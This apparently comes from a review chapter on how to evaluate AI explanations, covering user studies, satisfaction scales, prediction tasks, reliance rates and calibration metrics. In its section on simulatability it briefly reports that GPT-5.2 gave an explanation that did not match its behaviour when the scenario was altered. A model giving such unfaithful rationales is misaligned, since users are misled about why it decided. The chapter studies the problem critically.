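Truss and colleagues tested captions written by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave it seven visualisations, including a SHAP beeswarm plot and a heat map of a circuit board, with background on each model and task. In each caption, GPT-5.6 Sol explained what the AI was for, what kind of chart it was, how to read it, what it showed in this instance and what it meant in practice, and gave an example or analogy.

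In August 2026, 128 online participants rated all seven visualisations twice, with and without the captions. The outcome was half perceived understanding, measured by agreement with "I understand how the model works", and half trust in the model's prediction.

| Rating out of 5 | Chart alone | Chart with caption | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

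Both increases were statistically significant. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit-board heat map (0.53) and the beeswarm plot (0.41), which people had found hardest to understand without captions. An earlier run with 63 people and captions from GPT-4o gave similar results. So the captions reliably made people feel they understood the model better.

The study can't show whether participants understood it better, because they didn't have to answer factual questions about a chart or predict what a model would do. A caption could raise these ratings even if it added something false, for example by telling the loan customer that she needed both facts when either was enough. Truss and colleagues warn that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and they recommend testing comprehension and error detection, especially where the stakes are high.

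The trust result is even harder to interpret, because the study didn't compare right and wrong predictions or ask participants to act on a prediction. The captions could therefore have improved trust calibration, worsened it or left it unchanged.

Some captions also contained information that could raise trust without explaining anything. The researchers had told the language model to include accuracy improvements from the source studies when these were available. The circuit-board caption, for example, quoted the gain in inspectors' accuracy from the Siemens experiment. A reader might reasonably trust the system more after learning this, even if she didn't know how to read the heat map.

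In the researchers' analysis, almost all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) went together with the increase in perceived understanding. But they did not vary understanding independently, and the same people rated their trust and understanding at the same time, so someone who simply liked the captions could have rated both higher.

The study also had no text-only group. It shows that people preferred a chart with a caption to one without, but not whether the chart added anything to the caption.

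### Explaining how a model reads faces

*Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues, 2025) included a text-only group. The study's model classifies the emotion in a photograph of a face. A program then lists the muscle movements it detects, such as a raised inner brow or a wrinkled nose, and presents them as words, as outlines on the relevant parts of the face, or as both. The study had seven groups of 40 people. Three groups each saw a different one of these versions, three saw LIME, SHAP or saliency maps, and one saw no explanation.

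After 14 examples of the model's right and wrong answers, participants saw 28 new faces. They said which emotion each face showed and which emotion they thought the model would predict. The model was wrong on half of these faces, so a participant who always expected it to give the correct emotion would have predicted its answer only half the time.

People given both text and outlines predicted the model's answers significantly better than people given outlines alone or no explanation. People given text alone also did significantly better than those given no explanation. Nahulanthran and colleagues conclude that the combination was better than either mode alone, but they do not report a significant advantage over text alone. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the text.

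This comparison of modes isn't quite fair, because the text "nose wrinkled" names a movement, while an outline around the nose shows only where something happened. The researchers acknowledge this difference and plan to try animation.

The text may also have revealed which emotion the model predicted. The program that detected the muscle movements used that prediction as one of its inputs. If the model predicted disgust, the program may have been more likely to list a wrinkled nose, and participants could then guess "disgust" from the phrase. Their guess would match the model's prediction even if the movement described had not affected it.

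Nahulanthran and colleagues also measured what they call appropriate trust. A participant scored a point if she expected the model's prediction to match hers on a face the model got right, or to differ from hers on a face it got wrong. Text, outlines and the two combined each improved this score compared with no explanation, but did not differ significantly from one another. Participants never saw the model's predictions during this test, so the score doesn't show whether they would have followed its advice. Their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the conditions.

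### When a second mode gets in the way

Educational psychologists have studied a similar problem in textbooks. John Sweller, Paul Chandler, Richard Mayer and others found that pictures and text can help or interfere with each other.

The split-attention effect occurs when readers need both a picture and a text but have to look back and forth to combine them. For example, when a proof is printed under a geometry diagram, students have to remember each step while they search for the angle it refers to. They usually learn more easily if each step is next to its angle.

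The redundancy effect occurs when either the picture or the text is enough on its own and the other only repeats it. If a labelled diagram clearly shows how blood flows through the heart, a paragraph describing the same route can make learning harder, because students spend effort reading it and checking it against the diagram. Whether a text is redundant depends on the reader, since a beginner may need a caption that would distract an expert.

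The X-ray study shows little sign of either effect. Its text and heat maps contained different information, so redundancy was unlikely, but clinicians had to match the words to places on the image. Participants took 36.0 seconds per case with advice alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding a heat map to the text therefore took only 0.3 seconds longer, and the difference was not significant. Clinicians may have combined the two easily or barely looked at the map. Their higher accuracy in the revealing and convincing cases suggests that they used it at least some of the time.

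Redundancy was more likely in the facial-expression study, because the words and the outlines came from the same list of movements. If redundancy was harmful, people with both modes should have done worse than people with text alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

The captioned charts fit the idea of redundancy better. People who rarely used explainable-AI tools gained more from the captions than frequent users did, which would make sense if experienced users already knew what the captions said. But experienced users also gave higher ratings overall, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale. The circuit-board caption was nearly 200 words long, but people spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions, and the difference was not significant. Some of them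 may have skipped most of the text, which would limit how much it could help or hinder them.

Designers can reduce split attention by linking the words to the image. *eXplainMR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mixed-reality system that teaches medical trainees to take ultrasound images of the heart. The system compares the trainee's current image with the next target image. If the left ventricle is missing, it writes "Try to obtain" and the structure's name, and puts a question mark on that structure in the target image. If a valve is visible that shouldn't be, it writes "Try to avoid" and the valve's name, and puts a cross on the valve. The marks change as the trainee moves the probe.

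The text and the marks come from the same comparison of the two images, so they should agree. They should also be faithful, because the system uses this comparison to identify the problem. A linked explanation can therefore avoid the weakness of Park and colleagues' system, where a separate network produced the reasons.

Sixteen trainees used either this system or one that guided them with arrows and shadows. Their time to find a standard view of the heart fell by 73.1% with the explanations and 55.4% with the arrows, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also report that the explanations helped trainees understand the anatomy and reason more systematically about their next move. These results are promising, but the system added text, marks and a three-dimensional animation together, so any of them could have helped. The study doesn't test whether linking the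 words to the image made a difference.

None of these studies tests whether linking a text to an image works better than showing the same two separately. Kayser and colleagues' materials would suit such an experiment. One group could read "fluid at the base of the right lung" below the X-ray, while another saw the same phrase attached to the highlighted area. If split attention matters, the second group should find it easier to judge the advice. The experiment would also need cases where the text and the heat map disagree, because linking them could make the contradiction easier to spot or make the whole explanation look more convincing.

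## Measuring understanding: questionnaires, knowledge tests and prediction tasks

Researchers can score an explanation with a program or by studying its effect on people. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) distinguishes functionality-grounded evaluation, which involves no people, from human-grounded evaluation, where people do simplified tasks, and application-grounded evaluation, where end users work with an actual application. It also cites *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, in which 58% of the reviewed papers had a quantitative evaluation but only 22% had a study with people.

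A computed score can't show which mode works best for users. If a program checks whether the contributions 0.5, 0.5 and 0 match the bank's AND rule, the bar chart, the sentence and the equation that present them all get the same score, because the program checks only the numbers. Other computed scores, such as the number of words in a text or symbols in a formula, depend on the form. But nobody knows how many words are as hard to take in as three bars, and the answer would differ between readers.

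Computed scores are still useful for checking faithfulness, which readers usually can't judge. A developer can use them to reject unfaithful explanations, but she needs to test the remaining ones on users to compare text, images and formal output. She can ask users whether they understand, test what they know, or have them predict what the system will do.

### Asking people whether they understand

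*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so the scale measures perceived understanding. Users rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agree with eight statements. One is "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Others concern whether the explanation has enough detail, is useful for the user's goals, and helps the user judge when to trust the system.

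To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. They report a good Cronbach's alpha, 0.86, meaning that answers to the different statements tend to be consistent. But the answers could be consistent because all the statements measure whether people like the explanation.

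They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that was not quite significant (p < .08). The published figures contain errors. The 42.75 average is above 40, the maximum for eight statements worth up to 5 points each, so the volunteers may have used the nine-statement draft. The test statistic appears as 0.455, but it would have to be about 4.55 to give p < .08.

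Even without these errors, the test would provide little evidence about modes, because all the explanations were texts. The bad ones were also sparse and partly false, and a scale that detects such obvious faults may still fail to distinguish an accurate chart from an equally accurate sentence.

The scale also needs changes before researchers can use it to compare modes. Its statements are about how a system works, but each loan explanation is about a single decision, so a better statement would be "I understand why the bank approved this application." Researchers should avoid statements that suit only one mode, such as "The explanation was easy to read."

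### When empty explanations satisfy people

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can be used to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which fictional Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone did ten practice problems and saw the best answer after each. A third of the participants also got a useful explanation, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. The rest got no explanation.

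Participants then did ten new problems without explanations. Their choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly increased the bonuses people earned for accuracy (p = .036) but did not significantly reduce errors (p = .073). People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty.

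This is strong evidence against asking people whether they enjoyed an explanation, but weaker evidence against the scale by Hoffman and colleagues, because two of the three satisfaction statements in this experiment were about enjoying the AI or working with it. Shymanski and colleagues also asked how much the explanations had helped. Higher ratings of helpfulness were associated with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32, compared with −0.07 for satisfaction with the AI), but the ratings did not differ significantly between useful and empty explanations.

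Even the correlation of −0.32 may be misleading. Participants saw their errors and earnings during the test and filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so people who knew they had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting ratings before they reveal any scores.

Adding more rating questions may not help much. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reports that, across 30 scenarios, explanations rated highly for satisfaction also tended to be rated highly for completeness, consistency and trust. Answers to the separate questions may partly reflect one general impression, which can be wrong. In the Graphionale experiment, people gave higher ratings to the format they did worse with.

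### Testing what people know

To write a knowledge test, a researcher first lists what people should know after the explanation. For the loan, the list might include that income and the clean record both counted, and that neither was enough alone. She then writes a question for each point and bases the wrong options on likely misunderstandings. For example, she could ask which facts would have guaranteed approval, with the options "high income alone", "a clean record alone", "only both together" and "none of these". Someone who thinks the OR rule applies will probably choose one of the first two.

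The score should allow for guessing. With four options, people who know nothing will get about 25% right, so a score of 70% corresponds to

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.60$$

of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

Multiple-choice questions detect only the misunderstandings that the researcher thought of. Hoffman and colleagues list more open methods, such as asking people to explain the system back to the researcher, draw a diagram of it, or look for mistakes in a flawed explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions another method, asking people why an AI system might fail.

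To score open answers, a researcher can break an expert's explanation into claims and count how many of them the participant also makes. In an example by Hoffman and colleagues, an expert's explanation of cruise control contains six claims, including that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The share of matching claims measures how complete someone's understanding is but doesn't capture errors, so the researcher should count false claims separately. If a customer writes "I needed both my income and my clean record, and a guarantor could never have replaced them", only the first half is right. Scoring that half alone would hide a mistake that could affect her next application.

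Coding such answers takes time, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative participants may be enough. A sample of that size should reveal common misunderstandings but is far too small to compare three modes.

The way people answer a test can also favour one mode of explanation. People who have read a text can repeat its sentences when they explain the system back, and people who have seen a diagram can redraw it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because people who do well on one don't always do well on another. In a study they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system weren't better at predicting what it would do.

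### Predicting the system's output

A prediction task tests whether people can use what they have learned. The standard measure is simulatability gain, which is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the system's output:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the gain by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the accuracy without explanations. It calls the result normalised simulatability gain.

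Suppose four groups of people predict the bank's decisions on the same new applicants. The numbers are invented:

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | – |
| Text | 72% | 12 points | 12 / 40 = 30% |
| Image | 66% | 6 points | 6 / 40 = 15% |
| Formal output | 76% | 16 points | 16 / 40 = 40% |

Normalising doesn't change the order of the modes here, because all three share the same baseline, but it matters when researchers compare different tasks. If the applicants were easy enough that people got 90% right without help, an increase to 94% would be a gain of 4 points but a normalised gain of 40%. But with so little room for improvement, a few lucky guesses could change the normalised figure a lot.

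In the counterfactual version, people see one case with its output and explanation, and then predict the output for altered versions of that case. For the applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, the alterations could be:

| Change to the applicant | Decision under the AND rule | Decision under the OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| She has a past default | Refuse | Approve |
| She has a low income | Refuse | Approve |
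| She has both | Refuse | Refuse |
| She gains a guarantor | Approve | Approve |

The bar chart doesn't give readers enough information to answer the first two questions, but the guaranteeing set {H, C} lets them answer all four if they also know that a favourable fact never counts against an applicant. The test therefore detects whether readers have the information missing from the chart.

The altered cases must not come with explanations, because these could give away the answer, as the description of a wrinkled nose may have done in the facial-expression study. Mayne and colleagues argue that changing one feature at a time fails to test how features combine. If the change is too large, though, people need knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. In an example they cite, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the new question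 is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, people would have to know what information the model has about the weight of a dollar bill.

A system that gives different answers to the same question causes another problem, because no explanation could make its answers fully predictable. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by sampling many responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifts the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the shift is at most 15. They exclude edits that fall in between.

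### Whether language models' explanations help others predict them

Most recent studies of this question use other language models as the predictors, because they are cheaper than people and can make thousands of predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The questions in each pair differed in at most two features, and five other models made the predictions. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalising.

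Mayne and colleagues classed about 5% to 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. They see the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack, which may be right. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained, so an explanation can help with prediction just by giving a sensible reason for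 the answer, whether or not it describes what the model did. This casts doubt on their use of the gain as a measure of faithfulness.

The results for people are much less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as predictors, using yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions. When they saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look very successful.

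Some volunteers said the explanations had misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to predict, wrongly, that the model would call police work dangerous. Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people to justify their predictions, which is useful here because her wrong answer alone wouldn't reveal what had misled her.

Explanations of the same kind raised the accuracy of the model predictors by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These figures aren't quite comparable with the human ones, because the models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Models are therefore a poor substitute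 for people in this kind of test.

Other studies with model predictors show how much the result depends on the kind of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage:

| Explanation of the model's earlier answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
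| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| A template quoting the most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| A template naming the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

All five explanations were texts, so the study doesn't compare modes, but it does show that "text" is too broad a category to compare with other modes. The rewritten attribution was more fluent than the template that quoted a sentence but much less useful, perhaps because the rewriting lost detail. An experimenter comparing a chart with text could therefore make the chart look better or worse by choosing a different text.

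Karvonen and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation. They gave the predictor, again a language model, three tools that read another model's internal activity, including the natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools helped it predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the other model's behaviour. This doesn't show whether the other model's own explanations would have helped. Overall, there is good evidence that a language model's explanations can help other models predict its behaviour on some tasks, but hardly any that they help people do so.

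### When a user has only one case to judge

Someone could predict an AI's answers perfectly without knowing which of them are wrong. A doctor with one X-ray wants to know whether the AI is right about this patient, and it may not matter to her what the AI would say about another patient, or about this one without the cloudy patch. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier research that found prediction tests a poor guide to how well people and AI systems work together. Even Karvonen and colleagues, who rely on prediction tests, write that doing well on them is "not useful in itself", since anyone with access to the model could run the altered case.

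Defenders of prediction tasks usually reply that prediction is evidence of understanding even when nobody needs the prediction itself. If a doctor can predict that the AI would still report pneumonia with the lungs covered in the image, she has a good reason to doubt its advice on this patient. Some users do need the prediction itself. A loan customer, for example, wants to know whether the bank would refuse her after a default, and she can't run the bank's software to find out.

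The reply works for customers, developers and auditors, who care about how a system behaves across cases. It works less well for the doctor, because she also needs medical knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and because an explanation could help her find a lesion without teaching her anything about the AI. A prediction test can help show why an explanation succeeded or failed for her, but the main test should be whether the explanation helps her make better decisions.

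### Questions that are fair to all three modes

A question can favour one mode even if the explanations contain the same information. If people can answer by copying a sentence, those given the text have an advantage. This probably affected the book-recommendation study by Delarue and colleagues. Questions about location favour images, and questions about whether a conclusion holds in every case favour formal output, which states this directly.

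None of the instruments above includes questions balanced across modes. The set below is one way to write such questions for the loan example, though nobody has validated it. Each participant learns from a sentence, a diagram with a bracket, or a formula that high income and a clean record together guarantee approval, but that neither does so alone. The researcher also tells all participants that a favourable fact never counts against an applicant.

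| Question | Correct answer | Mode it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts guaranteed the approval? | Income and clean record | Text |
| Here is a box for each fact. Which boxes belong together? | Income and clean record | Image |
| Does everyone with a high income and a clean record get approval? | Yes | Formal output |
| High income, clean record, guarantor: what would the bank decide? | Approve | None intended |
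| High income, past default, no guarantor? | Refuse | None intended |
| Low income, clean record, no guarantor? | Refuse | None intended |
| Low income, past default, guarantor? | The explanation doesn't settle this | None intended |

The last four questions should provide the main score, because they require people in every mode to apply the explanation to a new applicant. The correct answers differ, so nobody can do well by always choosing "refuse". The last question also identifies people who read more into the explanation than it contains. The researcher should report the first three questions separately. If the image group does better only on the boxes, the diagram has probably helped people remember its layout, and there is little reason to think they understand the rule better.

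Describing new applicants in sentences could also favour the text group. A small grid of yes-or-no entries would be safer, or each description could appear equally often in all three modes. Before the experiment, a few experts should answer all the questions from each version with no time limit. If they can't get full marks from one version, it lacks information that the others contain.

Real explanations will often fail this check. For example, a heat map can show the exact edge of a shadow on a lung, while the phrase "at the base of the right lung" gives only its rough location. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of the mode should leave out questions about the edge. A hospital choosing between a heat map tool and a text tool should keep those questions if its doctors need to know where the edge is, even though only people who see the heat map can answer them.

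## Measuring reliance, calibration and effort

A doctor can understand an explanation well and still follow the AI's advice when that advice is wrong, so researchers also need to record what people do with the advice. Asking people how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations.

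### Recording a decision before and after the advice

Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't show how much the AI influenced them. A doctor who agrees that a scan shows a tumour may have thought so already. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore use a design from research on human advisers. Each participant makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again.

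Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. If the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, she should switch. If she was right and the AI was wrong, she should keep her answer. They define a rate for each situation, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

$$RAIR = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice}}$$

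$$RSR = \frac{\text{correct answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

Suppose doctors decide whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. The AI is right about 70 scans, and the doctors initially judge 40 of these correctly and 30 incorrectly. The AI is wrong about the other 30, and the doctors initially judge 20 of these correctly and 10 incorrectly. One group of doctors sees explanations in mode A, and an equally skilled group sees them in mode B.

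| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 28 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

With mode A, the doctors end up with 28 + 8 + 40 = 76 correct answers. With mode B, they have 24 + 12 + 40 = 76. But they got there differently:

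| Measure | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Final accuracy where the first answer and advice disagreed | 72% | 72% |
| RAIR | 28/30 = 0.93 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| RSR | 8/20 = 0.40 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 22/30 = 73% | 18/30 = 60% |

Mode A makes doctors more likely to follow the AI's advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong. This does not change their overall accuracy, because they correct four more wrong answers but also abandon four more correct ones.

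Modes A and B would no longer tie if the AI became more accurate. Suppose it is right about 91 scans, while the two rates and the accuracy of the doctors' first answers within each group of scans stay the same. Final accuracy would then be about 91% with mode A and 87% with mode B, because the doctors would have fewer AI mistakes to resist. A less accurate AI would favour mode B. The two rates therefore help a designer predict the effect of a model update, although people may also change their behaviour when the AI improves.

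Researchers sometimes combine the rates into one number, which can hide the difference again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Mode A scores 0.93/0.60 = 1.6 and mode B scores 0.80/0.40 = 2.0. But doctors who switched in only 3 of the 30 cases where they should have, and in 1 of the 20 where they shouldn't have, would also score 0.10/0.05 = 2.0. Their accuracy would rise only from 60% to 62%.

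Schemmer and colleagues use a different test. They call reliance "appropriate" only if people with the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. Both modes pass, since 76% is higher than 60% and 70%. But it seems odd to call reliance appropriate when doctors abandon 12 of 20 correct answers, so "joint performance" is a clearer name for what this test measures.

### What the two rates show in real experiments

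Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. About half saw only the AI's prediction, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them (p = .05), while RSR did not differ significantly (71.9% without and 69.5% with).

They are too confident in concluding that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often. They argue that simply following the AI more often would also have reduced RSR significantly, but the published test result is compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten points, roughly as large as the rise in RAIR. Each person judged only 16 reviews, and on average only about four of these counted towards each rate.

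*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found something closer to the invented trade-off. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are confidence intervals, so the direction of each effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

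A single overall rate can also make an explanation look more useful than it is. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave combined advice and by 3.8 points when it gave advice in parts. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice.

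Leaving out cases where the first answer and the advice agree can also hide important effects of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person who never changed her answer relied on the AI or on herself. But if a doctor and the AI both miss a tumour, a heat map over an empty part of the lung might make her look again. If both are right, a confusing diagram might lead her to abandon her correct answer. Neither happens in the invented example, but researchers should report how often each happens in a real experiment.

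The before-and-after design may reduce over-reliance. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to commit to their own judgment first. Results from this design may therefore understate over-reliance in a hospital where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. Researchers could check this by showing a second group the advice immediately, though for that group they could measure only how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

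*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Twenty recorded decisions in two or more steps, and only four showed the advice from the start, often as part of a larger set of experiments. Ten of the 22 used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Thirteen measured over-reliance, which usually also counts cases where the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. An over-reliance rate from one study may therefore not be comparable with an RSR from another.

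### Whether people's confidence matches the AI's accuracy

People's confidence in an AI doesn't always match whether they follow its advice. A doctor might think the AI has a 60% chance of being right and still follow it, because she gives her own answer only a 50% chance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are separate concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. The Graphionale experiment is one example of this overlap in measurement.

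To measure calibration directly, a researcher can ask after each case, "How likely is it that the AI is right?" She then groups the cases by stated confidence and compares each group with the AI's actual accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses this measure for people's confidence in their own answers, but it works equally well for their confidence in an AI. Suppose one doctor rates the same AI on the same 100 scans:

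| Her confidence in the AI | Scans | AI right | AI's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points too high |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |

Her calibration error is 10 points. The gap between her average confidence (76%) and the AI's accuracy (70%) is only 6 points, because her underconfidence about the last group partly cancels out her overconfidence about the others.

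A second doctor says "70%" every time. Her calibration error is zero, but her ratings don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. The first doctor's ratings are more useful despite their larger error. On the AUC measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, the first doctor would score about 0.62 and the second exactly 0.5. An experiment on explanation modes should therefore report both calibration error and AUC, since a mode could improve one and worsen the other.

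The direction of the error also matters. *CRiDiT* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust, so a positive result means too much trust and a negative one too little. It ignores differences below a threshold, which designers can lower when the risks are higher. A signed difference is more informative than an absolute gap, but an error in the trustworthiness estimate would make a sensible user look badly calibrated.

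Ventura and colleagues show that the choice of cases can affect calibration. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Participants received one of five introductions to the system and one of five sets of lesions. The set of lesions explained substantially more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. Comparisons of modes should therefore use the same cases in every mode, because differences between cases could easily obscure the effect of the mode.

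The only introduction that reliably affected calibration warned that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotation, could greatly change the AI's output, and it affected only the ratings of individual cases. Participants also barely distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its estimated accuracy, so asking about all three may not provide three independent pieces of evidence. The accuracy question is probably the best one to keep, because researchers can compare the answer with a known quantity.

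Participants in the skin-lesion study did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but in *Learning to Trust* (2026), people became much better at interpreting an AI's stated confidence over 50 trials. The longer practice may explain the difference, but so may feedback, since the skin-lesion participants were not told the true diagnoses. A short experiment can show how a mode affects new users but may be weak evidence about people who have used it for months.

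### How much an explanation could improve decisions

Neither accuracy nor the reliance rates distinguish between kinds of mistakes. In the first example, the doctors got 24 scans wrong with each mode. If 16 of the mistakes with mode A were missed tumours, but only 8 of those with mode B were, most doctors would prefer mode B, because a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary test.

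Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, include such consequences by defining a decision problem before they evaluate an explanation. The problem consists of the possible actions, the facts the person is uncertain about, and a utility, or value, for each outcome. They then calculate the performance of an ideal user, who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

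One of their examples is whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. An ideal doctor who knows only this would do no biopsies, since 0.5 is better than the 0.4 she could expect from a biopsy.

Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups. In one, 70% have the disease, and in the other, 10% do. She would do biopsies only in the first group, and her average utility would be

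$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.6$$

The scan is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to her. If it were worth almost nothing, there would be little point in testing whether text or heat maps helped doctors use it.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user who already has the scan and the AI's prediction, if the explanation is computed from these two. She could work out anything useful in it herself. An explanation can help only because real people don't extract all the information in front of them. They therefore use the full value of the case information, here 0.1, as the most that an ideal user could gain, and compare it with three other quantities:

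- **Independent value:** how much an ideal user would gain from the explanation alone, without seeing the case.
- **Human-complementary value:** how much the case information would add for an ideal user who already knows what real people decided without the explanation.
- **Behavioural value:** how much better real people do with the explanation than without it.

This is useful for comparing modes because two explanations with equal information have the same independent value. Suppose a sentence and a diagram contain the same facts, and doctors score 0.52 without either, 0.54 with the sentence and 0.57 with the diagram. The diagram's larger gain, 0.05 compared with 0.02, must come from how the doctors used the two forms, or from chance.

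Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people identified deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped. So much of the benefit may not have come from which words were highlighted. Highlights might, for example, have made the AI look more credible, which would help whenever it was right. A comparison of modes needs a similar control, such as a sentence giving irrelevant reasons or a bar chart with shuffled values.

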